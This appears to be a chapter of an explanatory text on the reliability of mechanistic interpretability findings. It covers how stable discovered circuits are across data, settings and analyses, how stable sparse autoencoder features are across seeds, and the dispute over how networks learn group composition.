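Circuit discovery relies on interventions, so unlike probing, it avoids picking up information the model never uses. But repeating the search on new sentences often produces a different circuit. If a researcher finds the same circuit again, she still has to ask which mistakes the repeat could have revealed, since she probably kept most of the choices she made in the first search.

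### From scores to a circuit

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand, one round of path patching at a time. Researchers have since automated the search. An automated procedure treats GPT-2 small as a network of 32,491 connections, each of which carries one component's output to a later component. It usually has three steps:

1. Take a clean prompt and a corrupted one, patch a single connection, and record how much the output changes. This is the connection's score on that pair of prompts.
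2. Score every connection on every pair in a dataset, and average each connection's scores.
3. Apply a cut-off, for instance by keeping the 200 connections with the largest average scores.

For a connection e, a clean prompt x and a corrupted prompt x′, the score is:

score(e, x, x′) = output on x with e patched from x′ − output on x without the patch

Computing this exactly takes two runs of the model for each connection and each pair, or about 6.5 million runs for 100 pairs in GPT-2 small, so researchers tend to estimate it. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores all the connections on a pair from two forward passes through the model and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in a connection's activation by the output's gradient with respect to that activation. The estimate is accurate only if the output changes linearly with the activation. A popular refinement, EAP-IG, averages the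 gradient over several points between the corrupted prompt and the clean one.

The result can vary at every step. The scores depend on the sentences, how the researcher corrupts them, and the approximation she uses. She can take the mean or median of the scores and choose from many cut-offs.

Méloux and colleagues computed exact connection scores for GPT-2 small to see how much they vary without approximation. Across inputs, the standard deviation of a connection's score was often about half its mean, and with EAP it often exceeded the mean. The approximation therefore adds noise, but even when measured exactly, a connection matters more on some sentences than on others.

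Averaging removes much of this variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 independent sentences has a standard error of 5% of the mean. This is precise enough to identify the strongest connections. But the connections ranked 190th and 210th may differ by less than 5%, so if only the top 200 are kept, a new set of sentences can easily swap which of the two is included.

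### Overlap and faithfulness

Researchers usually measure the similarity of two circuits by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits have 200 connections each and share 170, they contain 230 different connections in total. Their overlap is therefore 170/230 = 0.74, even though each contains 85% of the other's connections.

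The overlap also depends on the circuits' sizes. If a circuit of 50 connections lies entirely inside one of 200, their overlap is only 0.25. Two random sets of 200 connections from GPT-2 small have an expected overlap of about 0.003. An overlap of 0.1 between two circuits of that size is therefore far above chance, but the circuits still differ in most of their connections.

Whether a circuit is found again is separate from its faithfulness, which is how well it reproduces the model's answers when it runs without the rest of the model. A procedure can return the same circuit every time even if that circuit reproduces the answers badly. Two circuits with little overlap can also both be faithful, for instance if the model has backup components and each circuit contains a different set.

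### New sentences and new settings

Méloux and colleagues measured both properties on IOI and two other tasks. In subject-verb agreement, the model chooses between singular and plural verbs, and in Greater-Than, it has to predict a year later than the one in the prompt. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, one of which Meta had trained further to follow instructions.

They varied the data by bootstrapping the original dataset, generating new datasets, and rephrasing the prompts. The bootstrap draws examples from the original dataset at random, with repeats allowed, until the new version is as large as the original. They made 100 bootstrapped versions and reran the whole search on each. They measured faithfulness by the circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

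Their main averages cover different tasks because they did not rephrase the subject-verb agreement prompts. The last two columns below therefore average only the five model-task combinations that appear in all three experiments.

| Change to the data | Overlap | Circuit error | Overlap, same five | Circuit error, same five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 44% | 0.43 | 38% |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 30% | 0.75 | 16% |
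| Rephrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% | 0.80 | 15% |

On the same five combinations, circuits from rephrased prompts have almost the same error as circuits from new datasets. Rephrasing seems to halve the error only when the comparison includes other combinations. The bootstrap circuits are clearly the least stable. Méloux and colleagues take this to mean that the choice of connections is sensitive to sampling noise, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts.

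That reading is doubtful because new datasets of the same size should vary at least as much as resampled versions of one dataset. But on IOI, circuits from Llama 3.2 1B had an error of 66% in the bootstrap experiment and 15% with new datasets. The experiments probably differed in some other way, such as the amount of data, so we can't tell from the table which kind of change matters most.

The bootstrap results also varied widely between tasks. The overlap ranged from 0.33 for the instruction-trained Llama on Greater-Than to 1.00 for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, where all 100 searches returned the same circuit. More stable circuits weren't always more faithful, so a researcher who judged by overlap alone could trust the wrong ones. For the ordinary Llama model, the agreement circuits had an overlap of 0.66 and an error of 80%, while the Greater-Than circuits had an overlap of 0.42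 and an error of 21%.

Changing the settings made an even larger difference. On Greater-Than, Méloux and colleagues ran seven configurations of EAP and its variants on the instruction-trained Llama. One produced a circuit of 28 connections and another a circuit of 10. The two circuits had almost the same error, 19% and 20%, but shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086.

However, the choices are not arbitrary, because the procedure consistently leaves out most of the model. When the team varied many settings at once for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than and collected 330 circuits, only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared in any of them. The circuits varied in which of those 464 they included. The most common connection, from a late MLP to the output, appeared in 92% of the circuits, but only 94 connections appeared in at least 30%.

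Méloux and colleagues advise researchers to rerun the search on at least 100 bootstrap datasets and report the average overlap between pairs of circuits and how much the circuit error varies. They tentatively suggest a minimum average overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. Only one of the eight combinations of model and task in their own bootstrap experiment, GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, reaches it. They also recommend justifying the settings, testing others, and varying how the prompts are corrupted. A researcher who finds a mechanism with only one set of settings should say so.

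### Thousands of defensible analyses

Psychologists sometimes check a finding with a multiverse analysis, which means running every analysis that a competent person might have chosen. Ajay Mahale applied this idea to the IOI task in GPT-2 small in *Explanation Multiplicity*, a single-author preprint from August 2026. He wanted to know whether circuits could serve as evidence under the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document their general logic. If two competent analysts would file contradictory accounts of the same model, neither account is good evidence.

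Mahale varied seven choices and took every option from published software. He registered his plan before the main run. One of the planned discovery methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. No circuit met the cut-off in 8,279 of them. Each of the other 7,561 produced a circuit that did, and a fixed program turned it into a short statement about where in the model its components mostly lie (early, middle or late layers) and how many there are.

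The two statements in a pair disagreed 73.2% of the time. The highest possible rate with nine different statements is about 89%. The most common statement (41% of the total) was that the behaviour came from many components, mostly in the early layers. The next most common (28%) was that it came from a few components, mostly in the late layers. Mahale proposes that a provider should file a claim only if at least 80% of the defensible analyses lead to it, which is the most lenient threshold he considers.

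He also calculated how often analysts would still disagree if they all had to make one of the choices in the same way.

| Choice that every analyst shares | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Measure of the circuit's performance | 59.4% |
| Method of ablation | 70.1% |
| Discovery method | 70.2% |
| Cut-off | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Random seed that selects the prompts | 73.1% |

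The last row matters most for judging a repeated result. The seed determines which prompts the analyst draws, and fixing it lowers the rate by only 0.0009. Analysts who used the same prompts would therefore disagree almost as often as analysts who used different ones, because the disagreement comes from their other choices. Rerunning the search on new prompts doesn't change those choices, so they are part of r in the shared-error model.

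This is compatible with the finding that new data can change a circuit considerably, because Méloux and colleagues compared individual connections, while Mahale compared broad statements. A circuit can lose many connections without its centre moving from the early layers to the late ones. The 0.0009 figure also doesn't measure how often a new seed alone would change an analyst's statement.

Mahale also reports that the median overlap between circuits was only 4%. Much of this low overlap follows from the circuits' sizes, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. In about 47% of the pairs, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other, so their overlap can't exceed 4% even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one.

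Differences in size also inflate the disagreement between statements, since a circuit's size is part of its statement. Among circuits of the same size, the disagreement rate falls to 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of those sizes. Discovered circuits are therefore more consistent than random ones. But two analysts with circuits of equal size would agree 73% of the time if the circuits were discovered and 58% if they were random. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the search found anything in the model.

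Mahale at first seemed to find the opposite, because random circuits agreed more often than discovered ones when he pooled all sizes. This happened because a random set of 1,000 or more connections touches every component in GPT-2 small and so always leads to the same statement. Researchers should therefore compare discovered circuits with random ones separately for each size.

The preprint covers one model and one task. More than half of the surviving combinations used the same performance measure, because the other three more often yielded no circuit. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160m. Until such results exist, the 73% is best taken as a measurement of one widely used set of tools on one task, not as a typical rate for circuit discovery.

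### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Low overlap between circuits is a serious problem if each circuit represents a different account of how the model works. It may matter much less if the circuits are alternative descriptions of one mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that they often are.

In their main task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence. After reading "A B C D", some other words, and then "A B C", it should predict "D". The rule is the same whatever the words are, so the team varied only how common the words were in the model's training data. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and drew three datasets for each of four levels of word frequency and a control mixture. Running ACDC on each model and dataset gave 75 circuits. ACDC goes through a model's connections one by one and removes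 each one whose removal barely changes the output.

Circuits from different frequency levels overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same level. The gap was small, between 0.013 and 0.032, but statistically reliable in every model. Someone who looked only at the connections might have concluded that the models process rare and common words differently.

In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections recurred in all three searches at a given frequency level. Yet when Makou and colleagues ran a circuit from one dataset on another dataset of the same level, its accuracy hardly changed in any of the models. Connections that seemed specific to one frequency level also helped at the others. Adding them to the connections common to all levels raised accuracy at the other levels by 81% to 97% as much as at their own.

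To test whether its methods could detect a real difference, the team trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token in the prompt determined which rule applied. One rule was to copy from the prompt, and the other was to recall an answer memorised in training. In six of the trained networks, ablations confirmed that the two rules depended on different components. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 and worked on each other's data. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

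This is good evidence that low overlap alone doesn't establish a difference in mechanism. The evidence that all the circuits share one mechanism is weaker. In the two-rule task, the rules give different answers, so a circuit for one rule will usually fail on the other. But two mechanisms that reach the same answer by different routes would both succeed on all the data, so testing each circuit on the other's data would not distinguish them. Makou and colleagues also leave open whether the models process rare words differently at particular positions in the text, or through different features inside the same component.

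Mahale tested whether his circuits were interchangeable by recording which IOI sentences each one got right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of sentences on average, but this figure is misleading because it includes agreement expected by chance. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of sentences even if their mistakes are unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, so although they got similar numbers of sentences right, their agreement on which ones was barely above chance. He concludes that they are not versions of one mechanism.

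His answer has weaknesses too. Average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on the circuits' size, and a third of the circuits had only ten connections. A circuit with 51% accuracy does about as well as guessing between the two names, so we can learn little from its errors about how the model does the task. For the most accurate circuits, kappa depends on a few mistakes, and two circuits could share everything that makes them succeed and still fail on different sentences.

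Makou and colleagues report that, in all but the smallest model, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. These circuits were right about 88% to 96% of the time, and if their mistakes were unrelated, they would have agreed on roughly 79% to 92% of examples. By this measure, their mistakes also seem largely unrelated, so the two studies may differ mainly in whether they count unrelated mistakes as a difference in mechanism.

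Makou and colleagues mostly used one discovery method and changed the words, and they checked that their circuits performed the task. Mahale changed the discovery method and included circuits that performed badly. A fair test of his conclusion would compare only his accurate circuits, matched for size, and check whether the activations inside one can replace those inside another.

### Making the result more stable

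One way to reduce the variation is to score connections more accurately. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces part of the problem to EAP-IG multiplying the total change in an activation by the average gradient, as if the activation changed at a constant rate from the corrupted prompt to the clean one.

Suppose the path has two steps. In the first, the gradient is 5 but the activation doesn't change. In the second, the gradient is 1 and the activation rises by 10. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 10 by the average gradient of 3 and gets 30. But the activation changes only when the gradient is 1, so its contribution is 10. The new method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), gets this result by multiplying each step's gradient by the change in that step: 5 × 0 + 1 × 10 = 10.

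Wu and colleagues proved that when the output is the sum of several branches, their score ranks the branches by how much patching each one would change the output. They also proved that the EAP-IG score may rank them differently. They then drew four datasets of 1,000 examples for each task and compared the resulting circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes. Circuits found with their score overlapped across datasets at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and were about equally faithful.

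Circuits also varied with the sentence template, and more accurate scores did not help with this. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 agreement sentences, and the circuits fell into two groups according to the template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost nothing across groups. If the model handles the templates differently, an average over both groups may not describe how it handles either one. Wu and colleagues therefore doubt that researchers can find a complete circuit for a task with countless possible phrasings.

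That conclusion rests mainly on overlap, so Makou and colleagues' argument applies to it too. To show that the templates use different mechanisms, a researcher would also have to show that a circuit from one template fails on the other. The grouping is still a useful warning that repeats within one template don't test whether the circuit works outside it.

Another approach is to accept that single searches are noisy and keep only what they agree on. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn this into a procedure with a guarantee:

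1. Delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability, such as 0.6.
2. Run the discovery method on what remains, and repeat with fresh random deletions 1,000 times.
3. Keep a component if the method includes it in nearly all runs, and exclude it if the method leaves it out in nearly all runs.
4. Treat the remaining components as undecided, and leave them out of the final circuit.

With p for the probability of deletion and τ for the share of runs that must agree, the procedure's decisions stay the same under up to r changes to the dataset:

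r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

A change means adding, removing or replacing one example. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. Deleting more examples extends the guarantee but leaves each search with less data. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty, because the researcher estimates the shares from a finite number of runs.

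The resulting circuits can be much smaller. On IOI, Anani and colleagues needed 13% of GPT-2 small's connections to reach perfect accuracy, compared with 30% for ordinary EAP-IG. They also applied the method to image classifiers and found similar circuits across random seeds.

The guarantee covers changes to the dataset but not to the discovery method. If EAP-IG consistently scores a connection too high, it will include that connection in nearly every run, and the procedure will certify it.

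The image results show that a stable circuit can behave differently from the model it is supposed to explain. Anani and colleagues made a circuit for each of 100 types of object and tested it on pictures of that object. On one collection of difficult pictures, the full network recognised the object 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. A circuit that reproduced the network's behaviour would have failed on most of these pictures too. The test also doesn't distinguish a circuit that recognises crocodiles, for example, from one that just answers "crocodile" more readily, because a network that gave that answer to every picture would score 100% on crocodiles. These circuits may be useful, but their high accuracy is not evidence that they explain the full network.

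### Testing one circuit

Once researchers have chosen a circuit, they can test it directly. Claudia Shi, Nicolas Beltran-Velez and colleagues developed statistical tests for this in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). Three of the tests check whether a circuit has the properties of an ideal one.

The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to do better on a given input. Suppose the circuit does better on 420 of 1,000 prompts. If the two were equally likely to do better, that count would fall between about 470 and 530 in 95% of such samples, so the researcher should reject the claim that they are equivalent.

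The independence test removes the circuit and measures whether the remaining model's performance still varies with the full model's. If it does, some of the mechanism probably lies outside the circuit. The minimality test checks for unnecessary connections. It adds random connections to the circuit and checks whether removing each of the circuit's own connections has a larger effect than removing a random one.

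Few circuits in real networks are likely to meet such strict standards, so Shi and colleagues added two tests that compare the circuit with random ones. The first checks whether the circuit reproduces the model better than random circuits of a given size, and the second checks whether removing it does more damage than removing a random set of connections. Researchers can also enlarge the random circuits to see how much of the model they must include to match the circuit.

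The tests were applied to six circuits from earlier research. The circuits that researchers had built into a network by hand had the ideal properties, while the circuits discovered in trained networks had them only to varying degrees. The hand-built circuits are a positive control because they show that a correct circuit can pass.

These tests estimate how well a wrong circuit would perform, which can't be learned from stability. The calculation is the same as for a probe and random networks. If 100 random circuits of the same size all reproduce the model less well than the discovered one, the p-value is 1/101.

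A pass on the equivalence test needs more care, because the test assumes that the circuit is equivalent until the data show otherwise. A circuit that did better on 8 of 20 prompts would pass, even though 40% is worse than the 42% that failed with 1,000 prompts. A researcher who reports a pass should also report how large a difference her sample could have detected, and she should test the circuit on prompts that weren't used in the search.

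A circuit's measured faithfulness also depends on which connections the researcher keeps when running it. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. Makou and colleagues compared this with keeping only the selected connections. In their largest model, keeping every outgoing connection raised the accuracy of one set of selected connections by 85 percentage points, so most of its apparent faithfulness came from connections outside the set.

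In the study by Makou and colleagues, all 75 circuits outperformed each of 100 random circuits of the same size, although many of the 75 differed from one another in most of their connections. Passing this strict test is strong evidence that a circuit contains connections the task depends on, but because each circuit is tested separately, the result gives no reason to prefer one passing circuit over another. To choose between two of them, a researcher has to find an intervention for which they predict different results.

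## Weighing agreement across training runs, models and sizes

A researcher who has found a circuit in GPT-2 small may next look for it in another network. What she can learn there depends on how general her claim is. She might claim only that GPT-2 small works this way, that all networks with the same architecture, training data and training method do, or that any network that learns the task does.

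If she trains a new network of the same kind and it solves the task differently, her claims about the kind and about every network are false, but GPT-2 small may still work as she described. She has to make sure that her search didn't miss the mechanism in the new network. If she had claimed only that most networks of this kind work this way, one exception wouldn't refute her.

A few successes support a general claim less than they may seem to. If only 47% of one kind of network had the mechanism, a researcher who tested four would still find it in all of them about 5% of the time. Finding it in all of 100 networks would rule out any share below 97% by the same standard. Even that would be little evidence about other kinds of network, because she hasn't sampled any.

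### Language models of different sizes

The best-known candidate for a universal component is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 language models through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In models with at least two layers, induction heads appeared during a short period early in training, and the models' ability to use earlier text to predict later text improved sharply at the same time. One-layer models showed neither change.

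The team also removed heads from small attention-only models and found that much of this ability depended on induction heads. For the largest models, the evidence that induction heads are responsible is only correlational. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that language models form induction heads than that large models rely on them for most of their learning from context.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked circuits for IOI and three other simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. During training, heads sometimes stopped performing a function and other heads took it over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Larger models tended to use the same algorithm and the same types of head. This is good evidence that the algorithm stays the same across model sizes. The study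 didn't test whether different data would change the algorithm, because all the Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order.

The team also found that larger models tend to have larger circuits. Such a comparison is valid only if the researcher analyses every model the same way. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, the combination of ablation method and corrupted prompt accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale) within GPT-2 small alone. A difference between models is evidence about the models only if it exceeds the difference between two reasonable analyses of one model.

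Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the IOI circuit again in GPT-2 medium and then studied another task in the same model, naming the colour of one object from a list in the prompt. The two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads. The model often named the wrong colour, and the team suspected that heads which suppress wrong answers in IOI were not doing so here. When they adjusted four middle-layer heads to behave as they do in IOI, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. This is stronger evidence of reuse than the overlap, because shared heads could do different jobs in each circuit, but then the adjustment would probably have failed.

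Agreement is much weaker for single neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues compared five models that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They ran the models on 100 million tokens and looked for neurons in different models that were active on the same text. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had a consistent counterpart in the other models. A claim that a particular neuron detects some topic will therefore seldom carry over to another training run, although a claim about a type of attention head may carry over to a much larger model.

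### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

A researcher can also test the sparse autoencoder she uses to study a language model by retraining it while keeping the model fixed. If a feature appears in one run and not in the next, the model can't be the reason, because it hasn't changed.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its autoencoder training was robust to the choice between two seeds. A more detailed comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) was less encouraging. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They then matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs that were most similar overall. Each feature has one direction for reading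 from the activations and another for writing back to them. They called a feature shared if matching by either direction gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times (identical directions have a similarity of 1).

By this standard, two autoencoders for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the features in one autoencoder had no match in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature assigned to it in the other run responded to fragments of longer words. A feature can therefore have a clear description and still not appear in another run.

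Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. They also found that the overlap was higher for smaller autoencoders, for longer training, and for an older type that penalises the total activity of the features instead of allowing a fixed number to be active. This may explain why earlier studies, which used smaller autoencoders of the older type, found over 90% agreement.

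In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They chose one as a reference and counted how many of the other 95 contained a close match for each of its features. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who used a stricter definition of a match.

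The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. The team also removed features from the autoencoder and fed the result back into GPT-2. Removing a set of stable features harmed the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

Even so, the unstable features weren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the individual directions changed from run to run, but the space they spanned together stayed much the same, just as two different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. In an artificial dataset with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane, those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 nearly always did. This shows that features can be unstable because they share a space, but not that this explains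 every unstable feature in GPT-2.

The team also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Language models could still describe many of the features well, as Heap and colleagues had found, but few of the features reappeared across seeds. The large set of stable features in the trained network therefore can't come from the text alone.

More training doesn't remove the instability. The unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The type of autoencoder mattered more. Two types that reconstructed the activations equally well had unstable shares of 11.8% and 3.8%. So if a feature fails to reappear, that is evidence against treating its exact direction as a basic unit of the model. But the autoencoder may have caused the failure, and a claim about the wider space may still be correct.

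### The dispute over group composition

Even nearly perfect agreement across networks can leave the mechanism uncertain. The clearest example is small networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements. The network receives two of them and has to output the rearrangement that results from doing one after the other. Together with this rule for combining them, the 120 rearrangements form a mathematical group called S₅.

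In 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve such tasks with matrices. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that combining two members corresponds to multiplying their matrices. It is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller representations. S₅ has a very simple one, the sign, which is 1 for rearrangements made from an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. Another, called the standard representation, uses 4 × 4 matrices. According to the proposed algorithm, the network does the following with inputs a and b:

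1. It converts the inputs into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. It multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. For every possible answer c, it multiplies this by the matrix of the rearrangement that undoes c, and adds up the diagonal of the result.

score for c = trace of ρ(abc⁻¹)

The score is highest when c is the right answer, because undoing c then leaves the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier described how networks add numbers and keep the remainder after division, and the method they described is a special case of this algorithm.

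Chughtai and colleagues first studied one S₅ network closely. The scores from the sign and standard representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in its outputs. When they removed the part of the hidden layer that corresponded to the standard matrix of the answer, the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. They then examined 56 networks, covering two architectures and seven groups with four seeds for each combination, and reported that every one used the algorithm.

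In 50 further S₅ networks, the choice and number of representations varied with the seed. The team therefore distinguished "weak universality", where networks share a family of algorithms, from "strong universality", where they share the same features and circuits. It found evidence for the weak form and against the strong one.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied the earlier set-up but came to a different conclusion. They trained their own networks, 128 on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the group for six objects. In their account, the networks sort rearrangements into sets called cosets. In S₅, for example, one coset contains the 24 rearrangements that move object 1 to position 5. A neuron adds one number for the first input and another for the second. The sum is zero if and only if the combined rearrangement belongs to the neuron's coset, so a non-zero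 sum rules that coset out. S₅ has 25 such cosets, one for each combination of object and position, and together they identify the answer.

The evidence for the coset account looked strong. For over 99% of neurons, the values varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and for most neurons they were almost constant within each coset. Removing the neurons that failed this test left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks. Reversing the sign of both inputs to the neurons did not hurt performance, as the account predicts, but reversing only one reduced accuracy to zero. Stander and colleagues also replaced the neurons' activation function, which sets negative values to zero, with one that makes them positive. The loss fell, which the coset account predicts and, they argue, the matrix account does not.

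They argued that most of the earlier evidence fits the coset explanation equally well. A network that counts how many cosets two rearrangements share will produce outputs that correlate with the traces, even if it never multiplies matrices. They found no evidence of the multiplication in step 2, except in the sign representation, where multiplying matrices means multiplying 1 and −1.

### What settled part of the dispute

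Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained another 100 networks on S₅. In all of them, each neuron used a single irreducible representation and had values that were nearly constant on cosets, the two properties that the earlier teams had reported. But Wu and colleagues argued that neither account explained how the neurons work together. The matrix account left out how the hidden layer multiplies matrices, and the coset account was consistent with many choices of weights, some of which wouldn't solve the task.

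They found further structure that links the two. In the standard representation, the matrices of S₅ permute five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, b and b′, so a full circuit needs 25 neurons. With x and y as the inputs and z as a possible answer, the circuit computes:

score for z = − Σ bᵀ ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) b′ × ReLU[aᵀ(b − b′)]

The sum runs over all pairs, a is a fixed vector, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. If z is the right answer, the matrix in the middle is the identity, and the product of b and b′ is largest when they are the same vector. But then b − b′ is zero, so these large products aren't subtracted from the score. This is roughly why the right answer gets the highest score.

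The account also explains why the networks trained by Chughtai and colleagues learned the standard representation much more often than another representation, even though the matrices of both are the same size. The other representation needs at least ten vectors, and therefore 100 neurons, while the standard one needs 25.

Wu and colleagues tested their account by using it to prove that a network is accurate. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly, and calculates the margin by which it scores the right answer above the wrong ones. The program then calculates how far the real network's outputs could differ, at most, from the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than this difference, the real network must be right too. A program can always establish accuracy by trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so the proof is evidence of understanding only if it takes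 less work. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair.

The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. Many of the networks without a guarantee differed from the account, for instance because some pairs of vectors were missing. A similar program based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network. This is only weak evidence against the coset account, because the team had to decide how to turn an informal explanation into a proof and may have been too pessimistic.

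Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew the coset account couldn't describe, and the results went in the same direction. This suggests that such results are about as likely whether or not the coset account is correct (a likelihood ratio close to 1), even across 128 networks.

The two earlier teams each found a real regularity and proposed an algorithm that would produce it. Results from more networks confirmed the regularities but did not rule out other algorithms that would produce them too. Researchers made progress by asking exactly how the neurons combine, and by using a test that an incomplete account would probably fail. Even the better account describes only about half of the 100 networks, while the two earlier properties hold for all of them, so a reader who went by agreement alone would have preferred the less complete descriptions.

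### From repeated findings to theorems

A proof can explain why a regularity recurs. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a network with one hidden layer trains on every pair of inputs from a random start, each neuron almost surely ends up with a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate). The result holds for any finite group, which could not have been established by training networks, however many were trained. But the theorem assumes neurons that square their input, an idealised form of training, and outputs that are still small. It supports the regularity that Chughtai and colleagues saw, but it does not support their account of how the networks carry out the multiplication.

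Researchers have also tried to reconcile rival accounts by describing them more abstractly. Some networks trained on modular addition seemed to add angles on a circle, and others to average points on it. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one algorithm, just as two programs can search a graph in the same order but store it differently. In their account, each neuron responds to an "approximate coset", a set of numbers that lie close together on a suitably arranged circle. Networks of several architectures, with one to four layers, fit this description.

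A more abstract description is easier to satisfy, so agreement on it carries less weight. McCracken and colleagues prove that any first-layer neuron that follows a simple wave pattern will respond to an approximate coset, so finding the coset adds no evidence once a researcher has seen the wave. A stronger test of their account is its prediction that the number of different wave frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the largest number involved. This fitted their networks well over a wide range of sizes, but it doesn't cover the simplest networks, which have one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings and learn every possible frequency.

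### When networks count as independent witnesses

Two networks provide independent evidence for a claim if whatever could mislead a researcher about one would probably not mislead her about the other. The table shows what the main studies varied.

| Study | What differed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Size, number of layers, presence of MLPs | Developer, analysis |
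| Tigges and colleagues | Size, stage of training | Model family, training data, discovery method |
| Merullo and colleagues | Size, task | Model family, type of analysis |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Seed of the language model | Architecture and data within each comparison, analysis |
| Paulo and Belrose | Seed of the autoencoder | Data and language model within each comparison, analysis |
| Chughtai and colleagues | Group, architecture, seed | Analysis |
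| Stander and colleagues | Group, seed, analysis | Architecture of the earlier study |
| Wu and colleagues | Seed, analysis | Task and architecture of the earlier studies |

Whether shared data and architecture are a problem depends on the claim. If a researcher claims that networks with this architecture and this data work in a certain way, she should keep both fixed and vary the seed. If she claims that any network that learns the task works that way, the shared data may explain the agreement. The cause can be something easy to overlook, such as how the researcher encodes the inputs as numbers. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, proved that certain networks learn irreducible representations one at a time, in an order that depends on this encoding. Networks with the same encoding may agree on the order even though another encoding would change it.

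Relying on a single analysis is a problem for every claim, including one about a single network. The 56 networks of Chughtai and colleagues provide plenty of evidence that the regularity exists, but they are little better than one network for ruling out an error in the team's interpretation. The later studies added more because they changed the analysis while keeping the task and architecture the same.

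Some shared causes are not reported in the published work. Nikita Balagansky and colleagues matched autoencoder features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2, using the public collection Gemma Scope. Good matches seemed to show that features persist from layer to layer. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the developers that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same random seed. They think the good matches probably depend on this, since a shared starting point may be enough to give autoencoders similar features.

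## Five surprising findings and what later work made of them

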